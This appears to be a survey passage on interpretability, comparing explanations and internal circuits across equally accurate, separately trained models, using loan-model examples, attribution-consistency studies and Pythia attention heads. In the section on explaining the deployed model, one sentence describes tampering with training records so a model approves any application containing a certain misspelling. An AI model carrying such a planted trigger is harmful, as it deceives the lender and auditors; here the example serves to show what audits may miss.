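A more serious objection to using shared patterns as evidence about the world is that all the models are trained on the same incomplete records, which cover only people the lender gave loans to. The models' agreement may therefore reflect only the lender's past customers. If earlier staff rejected most applicants with missed payments and made exceptions only for those with rich relatives, all the models may underestimate how risky a missed payment usually is.

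Now suppose an applicant has a higher income, no missed payments and an address in a listed postcode, and the lender uses the postcode model, which rejects her. The shared explanation concerns missed payments, and she has none, so it omits the reason for her rejection. It could also lead her to look for an error in her payment history. Model class reliance would show that some accurate models depend on postcodes, but not whether her lender's model is one of them, so she needs an explanation of the postcode model.

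### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have had a similar argument about attributions for a single model. To calculate a Shapley value, one has to decide what the model's output would be if some of the variables were unknown. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the two usual choices. This thesis-length treatment writes $x^*$ for the input under study and $T$ for the set of known variables, and the choices are then:

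$$v_{\text{int}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x^*_T, X_{\bar T})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_T = x^*_T\big]$$

The interventional version on the left fills in the unknown variables with values drawn at random from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. Its attributions are "true to the model" because they credit only variables that the model uses. The conditional version on the right, also called observational, fills in the unknown variables with values that usually accompany the known ones. Its attributions are "true to the data" because they reflect the correlations between variables.

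The loan models show the difference. Each model rejects a quarter of the 800 people with no missed payment, so if a rejection is 1 and an approval is 0, the average output is 0.25. Both models reject someone with a low income and a listed postcode, and the attributions for that person must account for the gap between 1 and 0.25.

| Method | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Income 0.75, postcode 0 | Income 0, postcode 0.75 |
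| Conditional | Income 0.5, postcode 0.25 | Income 0.25, postcode 0.5 |

In the postcode model, income gets a conditional score of 0.25 because 75% of people with low incomes live in listed postcodes. Income therefore helps predict the model's output, although the model never uses it. The two models' conditional scores are also closer together than their interventional scores. If low incomes and listed postcodes always occurred together, both variables would get a conditional score of 0.375 in both models, and nobody could tell the models apart by these scores.

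An attribution that is true to the data still explains one model's output rather than describing a pattern shared by several models. But like a shared pattern, it has an advantage for someone studying defaults and a disadvantage for the rejected applicant. The conditional method gives her higher income a score of about −0.08 in the postcode model, as if it had counted in her favour.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice between the two methods depends on the application. This seems correct for the loan case, where the lender and the applicant have different questions about the same numbers. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy".

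### Accidents of a training run

Chen and colleagues prefer shared patterns for a different reason. A network may learn knowledge that other networks also learn, while also fitting patterns that have little to do with the task. They expect the shared knowledge to transfer between models and the unrelated patterns to be "over-fitted by a single model". Comparing networks can therefore filter out patterns that arose by chance in one training run. If A and B differ only in their seeds, B's response to "they said" is one of these chance patterns, and a researcher who wants to know how networks recognise negative reviews has good reason to ignore it.

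Chance differences between training runs affect what a network does. In *"Twin Studies" of Factors in OOD Generalization*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a classification task that the training examples left ambiguous. The models behaved differently on data from outside the training distribution, depending on their random seeds and training settings. An explanation that leaves out whatever depends on the seed could therefore leave out the reason one of these models fails where another succeeds.

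Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that two language models that predict one word at a time can behave very differently even when they assign almost the same probabilities to text from the training distribution, and so have equivalent test loss. In the paper's three cases, the models differ in how they extend a rule to unfamiliar prompts, how they learn from examples in a prompt, and how well they respond to further training. Equal test loss is therefore a poor reason to assume that an explanation of one model will apply to another.

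General research is still possible. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues use the differences between their models to study what determines generalisation, much as twin studies use differences between people. This requires knowing about the individual models as well as what they share.

### The cost of starting afresh

If every network worked in its own way, researchers would have to start again with each new one. Olah and colleagues (2020) consider this possibility and its opposite in a passage of *Zoom In* that Trott quotes. If the same features and circuits appeared in all networks, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If they mostly did not, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allow for intermediate cases,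 in which only some lessons transfer.

This argument gives researchers a reason to hope for shared circuits, which would make research more manageable, but it is not evidence that they exist. Establishing that a pattern is shared also takes more work than analysing one model, because someone has to analyse several. That work saves effort only later, when researchers can apply the results to a new model. Relying on the results without checking would be risky, because the new model may be an exception. A sensible compromise is to treat the shared pattern as a hypothesis and test the new model for it, since testing for a known circuit usually takes less work than searching for an unknown one.

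Trott discusses the objection that automated tools could remove most of this effort. If software can quickly find the circuits in any new model, nobody has to guess about models they have not examined. He replies that a theory of generalisability would explain what makes two models similar or different, which would be a mark of scientific progress even if nobody needed it to save time. He also argues that automated tools would produce a huge number of findings about individual models, and researchers would need common terms to describe how those models are alike and how they differ.

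Both replies are good reasons for scientists to keep comparing models. They matter less to an auditor, who has one model to examine and would be satisfied with a reliable tool for doing so. If such tools become easy to use, shared explanations will save less labour, and the case for them will rest more on their scientific value. Researchers would also need to check the tools, and could use circuits known from other models as test cases.

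How much work a shared pattern saves also depends on what counts as "the same circuit". Trott accepts that doing the same thing is the minimum standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one. But he thinks other similarities, such as appearing at the same stage of training, make it more convincing that two circuits correspond. If they do the same thing but appear at different times, that difference may be related to other differences between the models. A match in function alone is also the least helpful kind for someone studying a new model, because it gives no indication of where to look for the circuit.

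Trott's experiment covered only a very simple type of attention head in closely related models. He says this was deliberate, because if researchers could not establish generalisability there, they would have little hope of doing so for complex circuits. But success in an easy case does not show that harder cases will succeed too, and Trott acknowledges this by calling it a kind of lower bound.

The other problem is that most developers do not release versions of their models trained with different seeds or saved at different stages of training. Trott answers that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, and that researchers can start with open model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Some questions, such as whether circuits lie at similar depths, do not require versions from different stages of training. However, outsiders who want to explain a company's closed model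 still have to extrapolate from models that may differ from it in many ways.

### Explaining the deployed model

An auditor needs to find out how the model in use treats people, including any fault unique to that model. For example, someone might tamper with the lender's training records so that the postcode model approves every application containing a certain misspelling. Models trained on clean records would not have this flaw, so a search for what the models share would discard it, and a better search would do so more reliably.

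Auditors also benefit from comparing models, provided they keep the patterns that the models don't share. Patterns found in only one model are a natural place to start looking for faults. Differences between models can also show whether a fault is avoidable. If the lender claims that it needs postcodes to predict default, the auditor can point to the income model, which is just as accurate without them.

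In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as how well an explanation fits a model. A second model therefore cannot make an explanation of the first more or less faithful. Their *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a wider set of explanatory virtues, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science, and recommends work on unifying explanations and universal principles for neural networks. On this view, an explanation that covers many models has a virtue that an explanation of only one model lacks, but it still has to fit each of them.

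*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) shows why agreement between models is not enough to validate an explanation. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when the weights do. With some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps changed little after the layers nearest the output were randomised. These maps looked much like the result of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a photograph without using a neural network.

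High agreement between explanations of different networks can mean that the networks have learned the same thing or that the explanation method depends too little on the networks. An edge detector, for example, would get a perfect score for generalisability across models, because it produces the same map for a given photograph whichever network it is meant to explain.

This does not count against shared explanations as such, because the test compares a trained network with a scrambled one, whereas studies of sharing compare trained networks with each other. A good shared explanation should be the same for two trained networks but change when either network's weights are scrambled. Interactions add up to the network's outputs, so if scrambling changes the outputs, at least some of the interactions must change too. But as the two-word example with "left" and "cold" showed, this does not guarantee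 that an interaction found in two trained networks reflects a response that both have learned.

### From "shared" to "faithful"

Chen and colleagues go further than recommending shared patterns for general research. They hold that an interaction can count as a faithful concept if it can be consistently extracted from different networks, and that other interactions do not appear to be faithful concepts. The argument needs four premises:

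1. The extraction method finds patterns that each network really uses.
2. Networks acquire accidental patterns independently, so the same accident seldom occurs in two of them.
3. Well-trained networks all learn the patterns that belong to the task.
4. A pattern that only one network uses has no place in a faithful explanation of that network.

How much a finding in network A adds to the same finding in network B depends on whether the method's errors in the two networks are independent. Suppose a method reports a pattern 80% of the time when a network uses it and 20% of the time when it does not. Finding the pattern "not good" in B then multiplies the odds that B uses it by four. Suppose also that A and B either both use the pattern or both lack it. If the errors are independent, finding it in A as well multiplies the odds by four again, to sixteen times their original value. If the errors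 always coincide, the finding in A does not change the odds further.

Chen and colleagues' method rewards agreement, so its errors in the two networks are unlikely to be independent. The second network therefore adds less evidence than a separate analysis of it would.

The second premise can fail even with a perfect extraction method. Networks that learn from the same examples can pick up the same quirk, like the word "sequel" in the earlier film-review example. BERT-base and BERT-large learned from the same general text before Chen and colleagues trained both further on the same film reviews. Agreement between them may therefore reflect their shared training text.

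The loan models are a counterexample to the third premise. They are equally accurate but use different information, because the task can be done in more than one way. More training would not necessarily remove the reliance on either income or postcode. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong networks converge on a set of "ultimate interactions", which assumes something closer to a single best solution. That may be reasonable for recognising a handwritten 3, but it is less plausible where several variables carry much the same information. Failing to find a pattern in network A is evidence about network B only to the extent that the two tend to learn the same things.

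The fourth premise is the hardest to defend because it changes what "faithful" means. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues use the word in its ordinary sense, in which interactions are faithful if a small number of them reproduce the network's output for every masked version of the input. They checked this for BERT-base on 15-token sentences, treating every token as a variable, which gives 32,768 masked versions per sentence. The salient interactions matched the outputs well. This check involves a single network and does not depend on whether another network has the same interactions.

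In the main argument, by contrast, Chen and colleagues say explicitly that an interaction can satisfy these conditions and still not count as a faithful concept, because other networks lack it. "Faithful" here seems to mean something like "belonging to the task". The interaction "they said" can be unfaithful in this second sense and still be part of any accurate description of B.

Elsewhere they make a more modest claim. They call shared interactions "relatively faithful" and more likely to be the underlying patterns that shape a network's output, and they write that unshared interactions are only sometimes the result of over-fitting. Under this claim, sharing is evidence that a pattern did not arise by chance, and the first three premises need to hold only most of the time. This is much easier to accept, although the strength of the evidence would depend on how differently the networks were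 trained and whether the researchers extracted each network's patterns separately.

The modest version also doesn't justify deleting the unshared interactions. In the sentence about *The Ring*, they made up 25 of the 50 strongest in each BERT model. The interactions account for a network's output only when added together, so an explanation that dropped half of the strongest ones would generally no longer match that output. Chen and colleagues display the shared and unshared interactions in side-by-side columns. A researcher can use the shared column to form hypotheses about the task, and someone affected by one model's decision can read both columns for that model.

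## Do separately trained models give the same reasons for a prediction?

The experiments on shared interactions compared networks in pairs, and no pair differed only in random seed. Researchers have compared attributions, which score each input variable separately, across much larger groups of equally accurate networks, including many that differ only in seed.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose networks A and B both label a film review as negative. The review describes a long, dull film with a charming lead, a loud soundtrack and a sudden ending. Each word gets a score, and a positive score means that the word pushes the label towards negative.

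| Word | Score in A | Score in B | Rank by size in A | Rank by size in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| "long" | 0.30 | −0.10 | 2 | 4 |
| "charming" | −0.20 | −0.30 | 3 | 2 |
| "loud" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 | 3 |
| "sudden" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |

Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked variables that two explanations share. The top two are "dull" and "long" in A but "dull" and "charming" in B, so the top-2 overlap is 0.5. Spearman's rank correlation takes the whole ranking into account. With $n$ variables and a difference in rank of $d_i$ for variable $i$, it is

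$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0+4+1+1+0)}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$$

It equals 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Sign agreement is the fraction of variables that push the output in the same direction in both networks. Here it is 0.8 because only "long" changes sign.

Each measure needs to be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random choices of two words out of five overlap by 0.4 on average, so an overlap of 0.5 is weak evidence that A and B have anything in common.

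### Retraining the same network

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks after changing only the random seed, the order of the training examples or the dropout rate (the share of neurons switched off at random during training). They used images of handwritten digits and 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema, a build-up of fluid. They explained the networks with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and with integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one.

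They then trained a simple classifier to guess which of two networks a set of attributions came from. If the classifier is right a fraction $M$ of the time, the pair's consistency is $1 - 2|M - 0.5|$. Consistency is 1 if the classifier is right half the time, as it would be by chance, and 0 if it is always right. For two networks trained on digits with different seeds, the classifier was right 97.3% of the time, which gives a consistency of about 0.05.

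SHAP's average consistency was 0.07 for that type of network and 0 for ResNet18, although both were about 99% accurate. It was 0.33 for the X-ray networks and 0.94 for support vector machines, an older kind of model. The paper's abstract contrasts 33% with 94%, but the first figure comes from X-rays and the second from digits. The high score for support vector machines is unsurprising, because training them has essentially one best solution.

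Two networks can have a consistency of 0 even if their explanations are very similar. If B's heat maps always gave one corner pixel slightly more weight than A's, a classifier could tell which network produced each map, even if both networks ranked all the other pixels identically. Watson and colleagues wanted a measure that would detect such small differences. Their results show that retraining changes the explanations in a way a classifier can recognise, but not how large the change is.

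Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, give a better idea of how much explanations differ between models. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks with different random seeds and another 500 with one training example left out each time. They drew 24 networks at a time and compared the attributions of all 276 pairs. The attributions were gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input variable changes very slightly. As a baseline, they compared attributions for different cases within the same network.

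| Dataset | Top-5 overlap, different cases in one network | Same case, different seeds | Same case, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Adult (income) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin (drug dose) | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

How much retraining changes the reasons for a prediction depends heavily on the dataset. In German Credit, two networks with different seeds shared on average only 1.35 of the five variables that mattered most for the same applicant. The small dataset may partly explain this, since the networks also disagreed about predictions. For 57% of the test cases, at least one pair among the 24 predicted different outcomes. The seizure networks' explanations of the same case overlapped no more than one network's explanations of two unrelated cases, even though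 the networks were about 98% accurate and only 6% of test cases produced any disagreement about the prediction. In the Adult data, agreement between explanations was high and well above the baseline.

Black and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. To illustrate their construction in one variable, suppose the label is positive when $h(x) = x$ is above zero. Replacing $h$ with $\sin x + 2$ for positive $x$ and $\sin x - 2$ for negative $x$, joined by a steep line close to zero, keeps every label the same. But the slope, which was 1 everywhere, now varies between −1 and 1 away from that line. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a function, so the theorem only establishes that labels don't determine gradients. The seizure networks show that something similar happens in practice.

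### Opposite reasons for the same decision

For someone affected by a decision, a change in the sign of a feature's contribution can matter more than a change in its rank. A rejected loan applicant's long employment may count against her in one model and in her favour in an equally good one. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) calls these contradicting explanations and works out when they can occur in a simple linear model.

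The model's output is $\sum_k \theta_k x_k$, with independent variables, and the Shapley value of variable $k$ is $\theta_k x_k$. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of strength $\alpha$ on large coefficients. Among all models whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible, the coefficient can lie anywhere in the range

$$\theta_k^* \pm \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{v_k + \alpha}}$$

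where $\theta_k^*$ is the best coefficient and $v_k$ is the average of $x_k^2$ in the data. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, $v_k = 1$ and the penalty is negligible, the range is $\theta_k^* \pm 0.1$. A variable with a best coefficient of 0.08 can then have any coefficient from −0.02 to 0.18, so two acceptable models can explain the same applicant's result in opposite ways. Correlation between variables widens the range. If the variable has a correlation of 0.9 with another one of the same variance, the margin grows from 0.1 to about 0.23, by a calculation that is not in the paper. Intuitively, one variable can take over the other's work, as income and postcode did in the loan models.

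Brunet and colleagues also trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two input variables and kept the best 3%, which had validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. At some points, these networks made the same confident prediction, but their gradients pointed in very different directions. We therefore cannot tell whether models' explanations agree by checking whether their predictions do. On three insurance and credit datasets, the Shapley explanations of models of similar quality were also inconsistent and sometimes contradictory.

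### Which random choices matter?

Retraining a network usually changes several random choices at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separate the effects of the initial weights, the order of the training batches and the neurons switched off by dropout. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular datasets and two image datasets, varying each choice alone or all three together.

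From each pool, Apicella and colleagues took an empirical Rashomon set, made up of the networks whose accuracy on held-out data was within a chosen distance of the pool's best. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) points out that some authors instead admit any model that fits the training data, which would include networks that have only memorised it. Apicella and colleagues then used four attribution methods to compare pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input.

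Varying the initial weights generally produced the lowest top-$k$ overlap on tabular data, while the three sources differed less on images. Varying the initial weights also often led to more disagreement about predictions, even though fewer of those networks came close to the best accuracy. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

Retraining a network from the same initial weights might make its explanations more stable, but this would only hide how arbitrary they are, because other initial weights would have been just as legitimate. Apicella and colleagues also warn that low overlap between attributions does not prove that two networks work differently inside.

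### Mean Generalizability and Relative Consistency

All these measures give higher scores when explanations agree, so the edge detector from the previous section would get a perfect score on all of them. Fel and colleagues therefore also check whether explanations differ when the networks' answers differ.

They train each network without one part of the training data, then compare heat maps of the same image from a network that saw it in training and one that did not. The distance between the two maps is $\delta = 1 - |\rho|$, where $\rho$ is their rank correlation. With five networks, each image gives four distances, because four networks saw it and one did not. Comparing only networks that saw the image would be too easy a test, since they might agree because they had all memorised it.

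$S^{=}$ contains the distances from pairs in which both networks label the image correctly, and $S^{\neq}$ contains those from pairs in which exactly one does. Neither set includes pairs in which both are wrong. Mean Generalizability (MeGe) is the score $1/(1+d)$ from the first section, where $d$ is the average of the distances in $S^{=}$.

Relative Consistency (ReCo) measures how well a threshold $\gamma$ can separate the two sets. With $S$ for all the distances together, it is

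$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\left[\frac{|\{\delta \in S^{=} : \delta \le \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta \le \gamma\}|} + \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{\neq} : \delta > \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta > \gamma\}|} - 1\right]$$

For example, let $S^{=}$ contain 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and let $S^{\neq}$ contain 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The average of $S^{=}$ is 0.3, so MeGe is $1/1.3$, or about 0.77. The best threshold is 0.6. Four of the five distances up to 0.6 come from $S^{=}$, and both larger distances come from $S^{\neq}$, so ReCo is $0.8 + 1 - 1 = 0.8$.

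The edge detector gets a MeGe of 1, but all its distances are 0, so no threshold can separate them and it scores 0 for consistency. Detecting such cases is the main advantage of using the two measures together over a plain count of shared patterns, which can only rise as explanations become more alike.

In their main checks, Fel and colleagues gradually damaged image networks by adding noise to the weights or by training on wrong labels. The MeGe and ReCo scores fell as the damage increased. A standard faithfulness score hardly changed; it does not depend on how good a network is.

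On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ReCo for ordinary networks ranged from 0.09 to 0.64 depending on the explanation method. Fel and colleagues also tested 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than their input does. At similar accuracy, ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for plain gradients but fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++. So a network's design can make its explanations more consistent, but not with every explanation method.

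The distance ignores the sign of $\rho$, so two maps that rank the pixels in exactly opposite orders count as identical, even though opposite maps may be what we should expect from two networks that give opposite answers. ReCo also lowers the score of some accurate explanations. For example, if A gives the correct label a probability of 51% and B gives it 49%, their answers differ but their reasons may be almost the same.

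ReCo's formula is also sensitive to rare cases. Fel and colleagues describe it as based on balanced accuracy, which normally divides by the sizes of $S^{=}$ and $S^{\neq}$, but ReCo divides by the number of distances on each side of the threshold. Suppose 95 of 100 distances belong to $S^{=}$ and the single largest belongs to $S^{\neq}$. A threshold just below the largest distance gives a ReCo of at least $95/99 + 1 - 1 \approx 0.96$, even if the other distances are thoroughly mixed.

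### Why two explanations may disagree

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ because the models differ, because the explanation method is noisy, or because two methods define importance differently. Only the first kind of disagreement is evidence that separately trained models make the same prediction for different reasons.

Running the method twice on the same model and input, changing only the method's own random choices, measures its noise. Suppose SHAP's attributions for networks A and B have a rank correlation of 0.70. If two runs on the same network correlate at 0.98, for both A and B, most of the disagreement comes from the networks. If they correlate at only 0.72, noise can explain nearly all of it. A standard correction from psychometrics divides the correlation between the networks by the geometric mean of the two repeat correlations, which in the second case gives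 $0.70/0.72$, or about 0.97. The correction assumes independent noise and is only approximate for ranks, but it shows that two networks can be very similar even when their noisy explanations appear to differ.

Agreement between two runs on the same model sets an upper limit on the agreement to expect between different models, and the comparison of unrelated cases by Black and colleagues gives a rough lower limit. A result is much easier to interpret with both. The upper limit can be low for interactions, since two runs on the same copy of BERT overlapped by only 21%.

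Watson and colleagues don describe running SHAP twice on the same network, which would have been a more direct test of whether the inconsistency comes from the networks or from SHAP. They do compare some digit networks with themselves, but the divergence is exactly 0 because they are comparing one set of SHAP values with itself. They argue that the inconsistency comes from the networks because it correlates only weakly with two measures of explanation quality. Their results with integrated gradients are better evidence, since this method returns the same scores each time if the starting image and the number of steps are fixed, and consistency was still 0 for the digit networks. The gradients that Black and colleagues used also involve no random sampling, so noise in the method can't explain the low overlap in the seizure data.

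Applying two explanation methods to the same model shows how much the result depends on the definition of importance. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that six popular methods often disagreed on four real datasets, for many types of model. Researchers should therefore use the same method and settings for every model they compare, including the values that replace hidden variables. They can then repeat the comparison with another method. A conclusion that holds under several methods is less likely to depend on one definition of importance. For example, Apicella and colleagues generally found that, on tabular data, networks with different initial weights disagreed most under each method.

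### Averaging over many models

One response to unstable explanations is to average them. Black and colleagues did this with ensembles, groups of networks that vote on each prediction. When they averaged the members' attributions, agreement between ensembles was roughly double that between single networks on key measures. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also found that the explanations of ensembles pointed in more similar directions than those of their members.

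Their selective ensembles can also decline to answer. They give a prediction only if a statistical test rejects a tie between the two leading labels at the 5% level. An ensemble of five networks always declines, because even a unanimous vote would have a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.25%, if both labels were equally likely. With ten networks, selective ensembles declined 29% of German Credit cases but 2.6% to 5.9% of cases in the other datasets. No two ensembles gave contradictory predictions on the test data.

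An ensemble is itself a model, and the average of its members' explanations can describe it accurately. Someone studying the world rather than a model may prefer to average the explanations of separate models without combining the models. *But Are You Sure?*, a paper on uncertainty in explanations, supports this choice because it points out that when several models are nearly optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process that produced the data.

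*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also accounts for changes in the set of good models, called the Rashomon set, when the data change. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples, random samples with replacement, from a dataset of 124 observations. The Rashomon set contained between ten and more than ten thousand models, depending on the sample. In one sample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, where 0 means unimportant. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36. A researcher would have concluded from the first sample that good models can do without the variable, and from the second that they all need it.

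To calculate the distribution, one draws $B$ bootstrap samples and finds the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ of each. One then counts the share of its models in which variable $j$ has an importance $\phi_j$ of at most $k$, and averages the shares:

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}$$

Suppose three samples produce sets of 2, 4 and 100 models, of which 1, 3 and 10 rely on a variable. The shares are 50%, 75% and 10%, which average 45%. Pooling all 106 models would give 13%, because 100 of them come from the third sample.

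In simulations with a known process, the method separated all the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones, and its intervals contained the true importance about 95% of the time. Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes associated with high levels of HIV RNA in infected cells, using small decision trees and 738 bootstrap samples. The gene LINC00486, which nobody had linked to HIV before, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. The range used in model class reliance included zero in 96.2% of the samples, so it would rarely have picked out this gene. However, the cells came from only two donors. Resampling shows whether the result is stable for similar cells from these two people, but can't replace data from more patients.

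The link to the real process also depends on the assumption that models that match its loss also match its variable importance. That assumption fails if two variables carry exactly the same information, because a model can then use the wrong one without losing accuracy. The method also requires the complete Rashomon set, which researchers can compute for small decision trees and some linear models but not for DNNs.

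Even a perfect average of several models' attributions may not describe any of those models. In the earlier loan example, for an applicant with a low income and a listed postcode, the interventional attribution was 0.75 for income in the income model and 0.75 for postcode in the postcode model. The average gives each variable 0.375. Changing the postcode leaves the income model's output the same but changes the postcode model's output from rejection to approval, so the average is wrong about both. It would be right for a third model that averaged their outputs, because that model's Shapley values would be the average of theirs.

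The Rashomon Importance Distribution keeps more information than a single average because it shows how many good models rely on a variable and how strongly. But a researcher can't tell from the 78.4% for LINC00486 whether a particular tree uses the gene. They would have to measure that tree's reliance separately, and could then compare it with the distribution to see whether the tree is typical.

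## Do separately trained networks develop the same internal parts?

Apicella and colleagues warned that networks with different attributions may still work the same way internally. To check whether they do, researchers have to compare their internal parts. A feature is a property of the input that part of a network responds to, such as a curved edge or a negated adjective. The universality hypothesis is that different networks develop analogous features and circuits (groups of connected components).

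The strong form of the hypothesis predicts that networks trained for the same task contain the same features and circuits. The weak form predicts only that their solutions come from the same family, though each network may develop a different one.

Suppose two small networks learn to add hours on a 12-hour clock. Network A turns each hour into an angle of 30° and adds the angles. For 3 + 4, it adds 90° and 120° to get 210°, which stands for 7. Network B uses 150° per hour, so it adds 450° and 600° to get 1,050°, the same direction as 330°. Only 7 has that direction in B, so B also gets the right answer. But a neuron in A that responds most strongly to 12 also responds to 11 and 1, while its counterpart in B also responds to 5 and 7. These two networks therefore satisfy the weak form but not the strong form.

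*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) found mixed evidence that separately trained networks develop the same parts. Its small networks learned group operations, a class of calculations that includes clock arithmetic. The networks used circuits from the same family, but the particular circuits varied from one network to another.

The weak form is informative only if the family excludes some solutions that would work. For example, a network could memorise all 144 sums on the clock. If the family included memorisation too, we would learn very little from finding that every network belongs to it.

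### What makes two parts the same?

Trott proposes five axes along which parts of two language models may correspond.

| Axis | What the two parts have in common | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both models have a head that attends to the previous word |
| Developmental | When they appear during training | The head appears after about 2 billion words of text in both |
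| Positional | Their layer, counted from the start or as a fraction of the model's depth | The head is about halfway through both models |
| Relational | How they interact with other parts | The head passes information to the same kind of head in both |
| Configurational | The region or shape they occupy in the space of weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region |

A match on one axis doesn't guarantee a match on another. Neurons in the two clock networks could appear at the same point in training and in the same layer, but respond to different hours.

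Trott's most promising candidate for a universal part is the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came next, so after "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, it predicts "Dalloway" when "Mrs" appears again. Induction heads emerge in models of various sizes, develop on similar schedules and tend to have similar relative positions. They also work with a head that attends to the previous word, but this similarity is weaker evidence than the others because the pairing is part of the definition of an induction circuit.

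### When and where attention heads appear

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token (a word or piece of a word). An attention head divides its attention among the tokens it can see, in proportions that add up to 1. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the proportion that head $h$ directs from token $i$ to token $j$, its score for a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

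A head that gives the previous token 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 of its attention in a four-token sentence therefore scores 0.8.

Trott tested 36 Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). He ran each model at 16 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, on sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. He then tracked the highest score among each model's heads.

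In all four model sizes, this score started to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens of training data. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. The training curves of two models had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they were different sizes. In larger models, the score started to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

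The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but agreement was weak.

The striking similarity in timing is limited evidence that the heads are the same. Trott notes that several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens, so two heads with different jobs could also appear at the same time. Two curves can also correlate perfectly while reaching different heights, for example if one model's score rose from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's from 0.1 to 0.3 at the same checkpoints. The study gives only a rough picture of what happened after the first 1,000 steps, because 12 of its 16 checkpoints fall within them.

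The larger models may have higher peaks partly because each peak is a maximum over more heads. The 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads and the 14-million-parameter model has 24. Even if the heads in both were equally likely to attend to the previous token, the best of 384 would usually score higher than the best of 24.

Trott acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. A head can attend to the previous token without affecting the output much, so one would have to disable it to find out how much it contributes.

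Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did this for a related kind of head. They studied how Pythia distinguishes the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured performance by how well the distances between a model's representations of the word predicted people's ratings of how closely the meanings were related. In the main release of the smallest model, disabling two layer 3 heads that attended strongly to the word before "lamb" reduced performance more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. In the 410-million-parameter model, disabling six heads had an effect about 30 times smaller, perhaps because other heads served the same function.

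They also repeated the observations, but not the disabling experiments, on all nine seeds of the smallest model at all 154 checkpoints. Performance changed sharply at similar points in every seed, and attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. This agrees with Trott's result but is not fully independent support, because the models are the same and the heads that Rivière and Trott found partly overlap with those that attend to the previous token.

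Their work also shows how easily two parts can appear to have the same function. Both heads in layer 3 attended to "friendly" in "friendly lamb". When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other mostly attended to "of". The second head had been attending to the previous token. A researcher who used only the original sentences would have given both heads the same label, and could make the same mistake when comparing heads in two models.

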